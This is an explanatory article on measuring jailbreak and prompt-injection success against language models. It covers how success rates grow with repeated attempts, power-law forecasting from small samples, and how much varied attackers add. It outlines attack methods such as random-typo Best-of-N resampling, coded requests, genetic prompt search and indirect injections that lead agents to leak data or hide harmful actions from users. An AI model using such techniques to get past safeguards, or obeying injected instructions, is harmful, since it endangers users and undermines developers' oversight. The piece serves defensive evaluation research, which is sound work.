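# How attack success against language models changes with the number and variety of attackers

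## Attackers, attempts and success rates

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and often add filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. Some users look for wording that gets past these safeguards. To find it first, developers hire testers, run public contests with prize money and train other models as attackers. They then report how often the attacks worked. This success rate depends on the model under attack (the target), the number, variety and skill of the attackers, and how long they kept trying.

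### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and red teaming

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, defines it similarly.

In a prompt injection, an attacker adds instructions to a model's input that the model should not follow. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injections. In a direct injection, the user of a chatbot types text that tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, someone other than the user plants the text in an email, a web page or a file, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) reads it while working on the user's task. An agent that obeys may leak private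 data or delete files. Many applications are vulnerable because their developers put instructions and outside data into a single stretch of ordinary language, with no reliable marker of where one ends and the other begins (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

Red teaming is the organised search for such failures on the defender's behalf. Early red teams were human. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) released 38,961 attacks for others to study and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

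Human attackers are expensive, and earlier in the same year *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) had proposed using a language model instead. The model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies and penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting point. Under the weakest penalty, the rate rose above 40%. But this attacker, the most successful one, wrote more or less the same question each time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

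Automated attackers have since become much stronger. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues describe, against a population of defending models, using about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. In scenarios from a late-2025 public contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still think of kinds of attack that it does not. Defences have also improved. In the same setting, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that attack success rates had been falling but remained relatively high.

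### One attempt, step by step

Every test of this kind repeats the same cycle. The attacker writes a prompt to elicit a behaviour, meaning one specific forbidden result, such as an item on a benchmark list. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a chain of three random draws. An attacker model words its prompt differently each time, a target can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt later, and a judge may change its verdict on a second reading. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, therefore depends on the attacker, the target and the judge.

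The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model, and judges disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 1.9% from one automated judge and 7.7% from another on the same 520 answers from one model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a late-2025 contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for a verdict. For most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model scored whether the agent's final message concealed this from the user. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The organisers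 used attempts as the base, so a reader who assumed the base was submissions would misjudge the success rate by a factor of four.

### What "more attackers" can mean

The phrase covers at least four changes to a test, and they need not have the same effect.

More attackers can make more attempts, and repeating a request takes no skill. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. When they sent each request once, one of their three judges, a language model, counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, it counted a success on half of the requests, though the replies included some incoherent or unrelated text.

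Attack success can also change with the number of separate attackers. A second person has different habits and gives up at different points. How much this adds depends on the person, and someone who has read the same forum posts as the first attacker may contribute little beyond extra attempts.

The variety of an attacker population depends on the methods it uses, so one person with three unrelated approaches counts as a more varied population than three people with the same approach.

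Finally, strength means a higher chance of success per attempt. It can come from skill, a better attacker model, or the ability to see the target's replies and revise. Wallace and colleagues found that the same attacker model, given the same number of queries, succeeded more often when it could build on earlier replies than when every query started afresh.

Most real tests change several of these factors at once. In the 2025 contest, the 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Everyone could switch freely between models and scenarios, and could reuse a trick that had worked on one model against another. Doubling the number of entrants would have added attempts, some new methods and probably a few more experts, and nobody could have told from the totals which of these caused any change in the success rate. Gray Swan, the company that runs the series, had held six rounds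 by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Comparing rounds doesn't isolate the factors either, because the organisers planned to bring in new scenarios and the latest models each time.

Controlled experiments have the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one automated attack with three instruction templates against a small open model. The best template succeeded on 69% of behaviours, and the three together succeeded on 88%. Some of that gain surely comes from variety, but using three templates also means making three times as many attempts. To separate the two effects, one would have to run the best template three times and compare its combined success rate with the 88%.

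### Four ways to count success

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), which Wan and colleagues found in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that, despite its name, ASR is usually the share of goals met rather than the share of attacks that succeed, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one published comparison, the new method had 392 responses per goal to pick from, while the method it was compared with had one.

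Four measures need separate names.

- Success per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- ASR@N is the share of behaviours on which at least one of N attempts succeeded. ASR@1 allows a single attempt at each.
- Union coverage is the share of behaviours on which at least one attacker, or one variant of an attack, succeeded. To compute it, list the behaviours that each attacker broke, merge the lists, and divide by the number of behaviours tested.
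- The share of attackers who succeed counts people or programs with at least one success.

A hypothetical test shows how much these success rates can differ. Five attackers each make 20 attempts on each of 10 behaviours, for a total of 1,000 attempts, or 100 per behaviour. One attacker succeeds 12 times, across 4 behaviours, and the other four attackers never succeed.

| Measure | Count | Result |
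|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 12 of 1,000 attempts | 1.2% |
| ASR@100, all attackers pooled | 4 of 10 behaviours | 40% |
| Union coverage of the five attackers | 4 of 10 behaviours | 40% |
| Share of attackers who succeed | 1 of 5 attackers | 20% |

All four figures are correct. ASR@100 and union coverage agree here because both measure whether any of the 100 attempts on a behaviour worked. The average attacker's ASR@20 is lower, at 8%, because the successful attacker scores 40% and the other four score 0%. Union coverage is no higher than the best attacker's own score, so the other four added nothing to it.

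The result also depends on one attacker, who produced all 12 successes. A developer who recruited only one of the five at random would have had a four-in-five chance of seeing all 200 attempts fail and calling the model robust. If the same 12 successes on the same 4 behaviours had been spread across all five attackers, the top three rows of the table would not change, but the share of attackers who succeed would be 100% and the finding would depend much less on who was recruited.

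Gaps of this size occur in practice. In the 2025 contest, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models. But at least one attempt succeeded for 13 of the 37 behaviours, or 35%.

### From one attempt to many

A simple formula links the chance of success on one attempt to the chance of success over many. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

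1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts. A defence that cuts p to 0.1% raises that to 693 attempts, which makes the attacker work ten times as long but does not stop one who can automate the work.

The formula assumes equal chances, meaning that p is the same for every attempt, whoever makes it and whatever the behaviour. It also assumes independence, meaning that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. The invented test badly violates the assumption of equal chances. At 1.2% per attempt, 100 attempts should break a behaviour 70% of the time, so about 7 of the 10 behaviours should have been broken. Only 4 were, because the successes were concentrated in one attacker, whose own success rate was 6%, and in a few behaviours.

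The same check on the contest data gives a similar result. If the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly, each behaviour would have received about 324. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that about 80% of behaviours would be broken, but the actual share was 35%. Contestants did not spread their effort evenly, which explains some of the shortfall, and some behaviours were probably much harder to obtain than others.

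The formula treats attempts as independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate success when they are not. Attackers who copy one another repeat the same failures, so their later attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. Attackers who learn from refusals succeed more often, as GPT-Red's developers found when they let an attacker revise its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty.

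### Four views

Researchers have drawn different lessons from all this, and four positions are worth keeping apart.

- Success grows predictably with the number of attempts, so a modest sample is enough to forecast what a far more persistent attacker would achieve.
- Different attackers matter more than additional ones, because each method breaks behaviours that the others miss.
- Attacker strength matters more than numbers, because one capable attacker that learns from its target finds what a crowd of weaker ones would not.
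- Reported success rates cannot settle the question, because studies count different things, allow different numbers of tries and rely on judges that make mistakes.

These positions are partly compatible, but evidence can test several of the points on which they differ. If growth is predictable, a curve fitted to the first hundred attempts should still hold at ten thousand, but if a single method soon exhausts what it can break, the curve should flatten early. If variety matters most, newcomers to a contest should keep breaking behaviours that earlier entrants could not, and a group of trained attacker models should stop being useful if its members all converge on one trick, as the attacker of 2022 did. If strength matters most, a single good attacker should already find most of what the group finds. The answers also determine how many attackers must have tried and failed before a developer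 can call a model robust, though sceptics about success rates doubt that anyone can give that number until studies count the same thing.

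## The view that success grows predictably with the number of attempts

A developer may be able to test each behaviour only a hundred times before releasing a model, while users can make millions of attempts afterwards. This gap would matter much less if attack success rose predictably with the number of attempts, because the developer could then calculate the results of many attempts from a small test. The case that it does rests on one large experiment from 2024, a mathematical explanation of its result, and a forecasting method that its inventors have checked against several attacks.

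### Ten thousand attempts per behaviour

The experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used a deliberately crude attack. A program added random typing errors to each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of forbidden behaviours, and sent the result to the target model. A language model then judged the reply. If the judge found nothing harmful, the program added new random errors to the original request and tried again, up to 10,000 times, without using the results of earlier attempts. People reviewed every reply that the judge had flagged, because even a judge that is rarely wrong will make some mistakes over 10,000 attempts.

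Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once, without any garbling. With repeated garbled attempts, it complied with 41% of them within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance rose fastest over the early attempts, then kept rising more slowly. Both models and these percentages are long out of date, but later researchers took up the pattern of growth.

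Hughes and colleagues found a scale on which this growth looks regular. Take the natural logarithm of the success rate and drop the minus sign. The result, −log(ASR), is 0 when every behaviour has broken and gets larger as the success rate gets smaller. When they plotted it against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, most targets gave something close to a straight line, which means that

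−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a reflects the target's initial resistance, and b reflects how quickly that resistance declines. The equation is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor.

Readers can check this by hand from the published figures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) falls from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.467 at 1,000, a factor of 0.53. Multiplying by the same factor again gives a prediction of 0.246 at 10,000 attempts, or a success rate of 78.2%. The observed rate was 78.0%. The same calculation works for the other five targets in the cost table that Hughes and colleagues published.

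| Target | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000, calculated from the first two | ASR@10,000, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 49.7% |

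The largest error is just over one percentage point. But this test is easier than a real forecast, because Hughes and colleagues calculated the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts by resampling the full record, so those rates already contain information from later attempts. When they used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the rate at 10,000, the average error was 4.4 points. The average error was 6.3 points for versions of the attack that used images and 2.5 points for those that used speech, both of which they ran to 7,200 attempts.

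These forecasts were usually too low where the final success rate was high. The team attributed part of the error to its resampling method, which assigned zero chance of success to any behaviour that the first 1,000 attempts had failed to elicit. When the team assigned small chances to those behaviours instead, the error fell from 3.3 points to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5.0 to 3.3 on GPT-4o, but two of the image forecasts became too high, by 32 and 26 points. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on the assumptions made about behaviours not yet elicited.

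### Where the power law comes from

A power law is an odd thing to find here. On a single behaviour where each attempt has a 1% chance p of success, the chance that all N fail, (1 − p)^N, is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This is exponential decline, and it is far steeper than anything in the table. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the jailbreaking data and plotted the behaviours one by one. Each followed the exponential curve, as the arithmetic says it must. Only the average over behaviours followed a power law. (The monkeys in the title come from an earlier paper, which found the same pattern when models made repeated attempts at maths problems.)

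This is because behaviours differ greatly in how hard they are to elicit. If every behaviour on the list had the same chance p of being elicited on each attempt, the share still unbroken after N attempts would be (1 − p)^N, and the average would decline exponentially too.

Suppose instead that half the behaviours have a 1 in 10 chance of being broken per attempt, a quarter have a 1 in 100 chance, an eighth have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and a tenth as likely to break per attempt. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the first group, most of the second and few of the rest have been broken, which leaves 33% of the list unbroken. That share falls to 16% after 1,000 attempts and 8% after 10,000. The unbroken share of each group falls exponentially, but the unbroken share of the whole list halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which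 is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

The general derivation replaces the groups with a continuous spread. Let f(p) be the density of behaviours whose chance per attempt is p. The share still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over the list:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

If N is large, (1 − p)^N is practically zero unless p is tiny, on the order of 1/N or less. Only the far left end of f therefore matters, and there (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN). Now suppose that near zero f(p) has the form C × p^(b−1), where a smaller b means that more of the list sits close to zero. The integral becomes

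∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−pN) dp = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Substituting u = pN pulls the factor N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves an integral with no N in it, which is the gamma function Γ(b), a standard extension of factorials to fractions. The last step uses the approximation that −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR when the success rate is close to 100%. So the b that Hughes and colleagues fitted describes how common very hard behaviours are on the list, and a is C × Γ(b).

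Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the spread of chances must have this shape near zero if the average follows a power law at large N. This helps with forecasting because it shows that the spread near zero is what needs to be measured. Whether an easy behaviour has a 25% or 75% chance per attempt makes no difference at a thousand attempts, since it breaks either way.

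On one target, the small open model Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that attacks succeeded for every behaviour on the list within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard behaviours to slow the decline. Once N is large compared with 1/p for the hardest behaviour on a list, the decline is exponential. The exception therefore supports the explanation for the power law, but it also shows that the law depends on a particular spread of difficulty across behaviours and doesn't follow from repeated attempts alone.

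Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why a list would have the right spread of difficulty. People who build benchmarks may choose items with a range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write up a tidy power law than a messy curve. Neither guess gives much reason to expect the same exponent on a different list. However, some evidence suggests that difficulty depends partly on the behaviours themselves. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 behaviours by how many attempts each had needed, the rankings for different targets mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The ranking for one model, which had a defence that interrupts harmful replies as they form, correlated less strongly with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5.

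### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the spread of chances determines the curve, a tester should estimate the spread. Fitting a straight line to the success rates is easier but worse, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law also holds only for large N. A short run may capture an early, steep part of the curve, and a line fitted to that part will be wrong once the growth slows.

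Feng and colleagues, who described an attempt as three random draws, by attacker, target and judge, built a forecasting method on this idea and called it SABER. They assume that the chances on a list follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero the second factor is almost 1, which leaves exactly the shape that the derivation needs, with α in the place of b. Working out the average then gives, for large N,

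ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations, the average chance of success on a single attempt is α/(α+β), or about 9%. The factor in square brackets is 1.69, so the law fails at N = 1, where it gives a negative success rate. At 100 attempts, N^(−α) is 0.158, so 27% of behaviours are unbroken and ASR@100 is 73%. At 1,000 attempts, it is 0.063, so 11% are unbroken and ASR@1,000 is 89%. A tester who assumed that every behaviour had the average 9% chance would expect to break 99.99% of them within 100 attempts.

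The same formula can run backwards. To break 95% of this imaginary list, an attacker would need about 6,600 attempts per behaviour.

In practice nobody knows α and β beforehand. The tester makes n attempts on each behaviour, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. This treats a behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts as one with a small but unknown chance, perhaps 1 in 500, and never as impossible. (For lists on which some behaviours really are impossible, Feng and colleagues offer a separate extension of the formula.) The version that worked best then sets β aside and starts from the success rate actually measured at n:

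forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken 27% by 0.1^0.4, or 0.40, which again leaves 11% unbroken. Starting from a measured point corrects for some of the ways the real chances depart from a Beta distribution.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks against two targets, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, with two judges, making twelve combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench behaviours to get a reliable value for ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 attempts per behaviour at random, used only those to forecast ASR@1,000, and repeated this five times. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors it lists average 1.66. The comparison method was off by 12.04 points. It treats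 each behaviour's observed success rate as its true chance of success, so it predicts that behaviours with no successes in the sample will never succeed.

An average error of 1.66 points is impressive for a tenfold extrapolation, but some of the twelve forecasts were easy. In five of them, the attack's final success rate was above 98%, where there is little room to be wrong. The average error in the other seven was 2.3 points. The largest was 6 points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so a developer who relied on them to estimate risk would usually underestimate it.

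The formula also worked fairly well in reverse, for forecasting how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per behaviour, Feng and colleagues forecast that one attack would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the behaviours, and it needed 484. For two other attacks, they forecast 382 and 197 attempts, and the true values were 320 and 223.

The forecasts assume a Beta distribution, which passed statistical tests of fit for nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. Forecasts for the two failures were still decent. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the Beta assumption and favours a log-normal distribution, which has fewer very hard behaviours in the far tail, though the two would differ most well beyond a thousand attempts.

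*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) raises a more basic worry by examining what a test can establish without assuming how success grows with the number of attempts. Suppose the tester knows only that 27% of behaviours survived 100 attempts. If the survivors are impossible to break, 27% will also survive 1,000 attempts. If all the behaviours are equally hard and the survivors were merely lucky, about 0.0002% (0.27^10) will survive. The measurement is consistent with any figure between those two, including SABER's 11%.

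Knowing how many successes each behaviour had narrows the range, sometimes greatly. Singh and Singh studied maths and coding problems that other researchers had attempted 10,000 times each. With 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on the maths sets fell to about 3%. No number of extra problems at 16 attempts each would have narrowed the range.

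Feng and colleagues found in simulation that a tester with a fixed budget gets the steadiest estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of a large number of behaviours. This holds if the chances of success follow a Beta distribution. A tester who is not sure that they do should make more attempts on each behaviour, even if that means testing fewer behaviours. The hundred attempts in the main SABER test look like a reasonable compromise for forecasting success at ten times as many attempts. They would justify much less confidence in a forecast for a product with millions of users.

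### When the weaker attack overtakes

One consequence of the law is that an attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse after many, which a test with a single attempt per behaviour would not reveal. Feng and colleagues used the same behaviours and the same judge to compare two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini: ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that makes a target comply, and the random garbling from Best-of-N Jailbreaking. ADV-LLM was clearly better on the first attempt, but the garbling had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the garbling had succeeded on 93% of behaviours and ADV-LLM on 75%.

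The fitted parameters explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, which implies an average chance of about 27% per attempt. Both values are well below 1, and a Beta distribution with such values piles up at the two ends, so on most behaviours ADV-LLM either works very often or hardly ever. Repeating it adds little, and each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of the survivors standing. For the garbling, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14. The average chance is lower, about 15%, but fewer behaviours are nearly immune, and each tenfold increase leaves only 43% of the survivors. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth in risk. By their own formula it is the other way round, since the unbroken share shrinks as N^(−α).)

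It makes little sense to call one attack stronger than another without giving the number of attempts, and the same must apply to defences. A safeguard that halves the chance that each attempt succeeds could look better at one attempt than a safeguard that makes a tenth of the behaviours impossible to elicit, but worse at ten thousand.

### One attacker, one target, one judge, one list

Each pair of α and β describes one combination of attacker, target, judge and list of behaviours, and Feng and colleagues warn against treating the values as constants that hold more widely. On GPT-4.1 mini, α ranges from 0.15 to 0.99 depending on the attack and the judge. In the garbling attack on Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the judge lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54 and the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 98% to 88%. If a developer patches the model during an attack, the target has changed and the old curve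 no longer applies.

The law also requires attempts to be independent and to have the same chance of success. Best-of-N Jailbreaking comes close to this by design. Schaeffer and colleagues note that its data do not fully meet the requirement, because the program sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, but they consider the effect minor. An attacker that reads each refusal and adjusts its next prompt departs much further from the requirement, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method. The successes of such attackers may be bunched in time. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack that revises its prompts in steps succeeded 477 times against Anthropic's Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. We cannot tell from that pattern alone whether revising helps, since attacks succeed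 on easy behaviours first under any method, but there is no reason to expect one fixed p to describe all the steps.

Combining two methods also changes the curve. Hughes and colleagues added a long prefix, taken from a different jailbreak, to their garbled requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the prefix, 218 attempts achieved the success rate that garbling alone reached after 6,000. Even a forecast that was accurate for garbling alone would have badly underestimated the success rate of an attacker who added the prefix.

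The assumption of a single attacker matters most when estimating how success changes with the number of attackers. Ten people making 100 attempts each can be treated as one person making 1,000 only if, for every behaviour, all ten have the same chance of success. Suppose one attacker succeeds on a behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 20. The first attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the two attackers make 500 attempts each, at least one of them is virtually certain to succeed.

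Over a whole list, the difference depends on whether the attackers find the same behaviours hard. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the 100 attempts on each behaviour could be split equally between two attackers, both with that spread of chances. If their chances are identical on every behaviour, they break 73% of the list, as one attacker would. They break more if their chances are unrelated, so that a behaviour that is hard for one is no harder than average for the other. By the formula, each attacker alone leaves about 35% of the list unbroken after 50 attempts. A behaviour stays unbroken only if both attackers fail on it, which happens for about 12% of the list (35% of 35%). Together they break about 88%, nearly what a single attacker achieves with 1,000 attempts per behaviour.

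The exponent changes too. If one attacker's survivors shrink as N^(−α), the joint survivors of two unrelated attackers shrink as N^(−2α), because the two surviving shares multiply. A tenfold increase in attempts leaves 40% of the survivors when one attacker makes all the attempts, and 16% when two unrelated attackers split them. Real attackers presumably fall between identical and unrelated. A curve fitted to one attacker's results can't show where, however many attempts it includes, because those results contain no information about other attackers' chances.

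## The view that different attackers matter more than additional ones

A success rate records how many behaviours an attacker broke, but not which ones. Two attackers with the same rate may have broken largely different behaviours, or the same ones, in which case the second added nothing. On this view, a new attacker is valuable only for breaking behaviours that the existing ones missed. The arithmetic is sound, but how much real attackers differ has to be measured, and most published figures do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra attempts.

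### Counting what the others missed

Let A be the set of behaviours that the first attacker breaks and B the set that the second breaks. The number that at least one of them breaks is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

The first attacker accounts for |A| of these behaviours, and the second adds the |B| − |A ∩ B| behaviours that only the second breaks.

Suppose two attackers each break 60 of 100 behaviours. If their successes are independent, the second breaks 60% of the 40 that the first missed, which adds 24. If they aren't independent, the gain could be anything from 0 to 40.

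| How the successes relate | Broken by both | Added by the second attacker | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| They are independent | 36 | 24 | 84% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 20 | 40 | 100% |

A weak attacker can add more to the total number of behaviours broken than a strong one. If the first attacker breaks 60 behaviours, a second who breaks only 10 others raises the total to 70, while a second who breaks 59 of the same 60 leaves it unchanged.

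The gain from adding any particular attacker can only shrink as the group grows, because a newcomer adds only the behaviours that nobody else has broken. Variety therefore also has diminishing returns, and a large group could already be too varied to gain anything from more.

Software testers have long measured a technique's contribution by the faults it finds that earlier techniques missed, as *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) does. That paper also measures the similarity of two techniques by whether the same faults are hard for both to detect. Two attackers' successes overlap less than they would if independent only when what is hard for one is easy for the other.

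### How far the union exceeds the best attacker

Maple and colleagues tested two families of attack on the same 100 HarmBench behaviours. In the first, an attacker model follows one of three instruction templates and revises its prompt for up to one, two or three rounds, which gives nine variants. In the second, the attacker sends the request in coded form, and the 36 variants differ in two settings. All the targets were small open models.

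| Attack family | Target | Best variant | Union of all variants | Variant sensitivity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised prompts | Mistral 7B | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Revised prompts | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Coded requests | Mistral 7B | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Coded requests | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Coded requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how untypical the best variant is:

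variant sensitivity measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. For revised prompts on Mistral 7B, the best variant scored 69% and all nine averaged 39.7%, which gives 29.3/69, or about 0.43. A value of 0.80 means the best variant did five times as well as the average.

The measure is useful as a warning about headline figures, but it depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a variant. Keeping only the three-round variants on Mistral 7B lowers it from 0.43 to 0.14. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 36 coded variants never broke anything, and leaving them out lowers the measure from 0.84 to 0.52 without changing the union. The measure also doesn't detect overlap. If two attackers each break 60% of a list, it is 0 whether together they break 60% or 100%.

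*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that differ more from one another. The researchers disguised each of 100 HarmBench behaviours in eleven ways, five in text and six in images, and sent them to two open models that accept both. With the best single filter in place, the average attack succeeded on 17% of behaviours on one model and 20% on the other, while at least one of the eleven succeeded on 66% and 82%. If attacks with those average rates had succeeded independently, the combined figures would have been at least 87% and 91%, so the successes overlapped, though far from completely.

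The eleven attacks also contributed very unequally. When the team added a step that decodes disguised requests before the filter reads them, one attack was the only one to break 18% to 27% of behaviours, depending on the filter. A second was the only one to break 6% to 13%, and none of the other nine exceeded 6%. By the team's count, four to six of the eleven materially increased the total share of behaviours broken, so a tester could have left out several of the others and missed little.

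### Variety or extra attempts

These unions also had more attempts at each behaviour than the best variant did. The union had nine attempts against three for the revised prompts, and 36 against one for the coded requests.

Maple and colleagues did not run the best template three times, but three runs could have broken anywhere from 69% to 97% of the behaviours. The result would be 69% if the template always breaks the same 69 behaviours, and 1 − 0.31³, or 97%, if every behaviour has a 69% chance of breaking in each run. The three different templates may therefore have done much better than three runs of the best one, or somewhat worse.

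Their results allow one comparison at an equal number of attempts. On Mistral 7B, trying three templates once each broke 48% of behaviours, while three rounds of a single template broke between 53% and 69%, depending on the template. On Qwen3 0.6B, the three templates broke 66%, and three rounds of a single template broke between 61% and 75%. The best template used alone therefore beat the mixture on both targets. The later rounds build on the target's replies, so this is not quite a test of variety against repetition, but it does not support the idea that variety is the better use of three attempts.

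He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave eleven attacks the same limit on prompts to the target, and their results suggest that the number of variants poorly predicts how much variety helps. One family of eight handwritten templates broke 91% of behaviours on average across five targets, while random garbling, the attack from Best-of-N Jailbreaking, broke 81% with 100 attempts. But another family of eight templates broke only 24%. The successful family included a strong template that broke 62% of behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B in a single attempt.

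*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) suggests a cleaner design that fixes the total number of queries and then divides them among the attacks, so an attack that adds too little for the queries it uses can receive none. Another option is to measure whether a different attack adds more than a second run of the same attack would.

### A second run against a second method

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) asked whether the safeguards that developers stack around a model fail on the same behaviours. To interpret the answer, they measured how closely repeated runs of the same attack agree. Their main target was Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak safeguards, and they used 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another public list. The attack was a genetic search, which recombines stock sentences around a request and keeps the most promising results. It evaluated a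 median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times from different random starting points, with no safeguard in place. It broke about 74% of behaviours per run. They compared the runs using a correlation, φ, which is 1 when two runs break exactly the same behaviours and 0 when they overlap no more than chance would predict. The average φ was 0.62.

From φ we can calculate what a second run adds. If two attackers have success rates p₁ and p₂, the share of behaviours that both miss is

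(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + φ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

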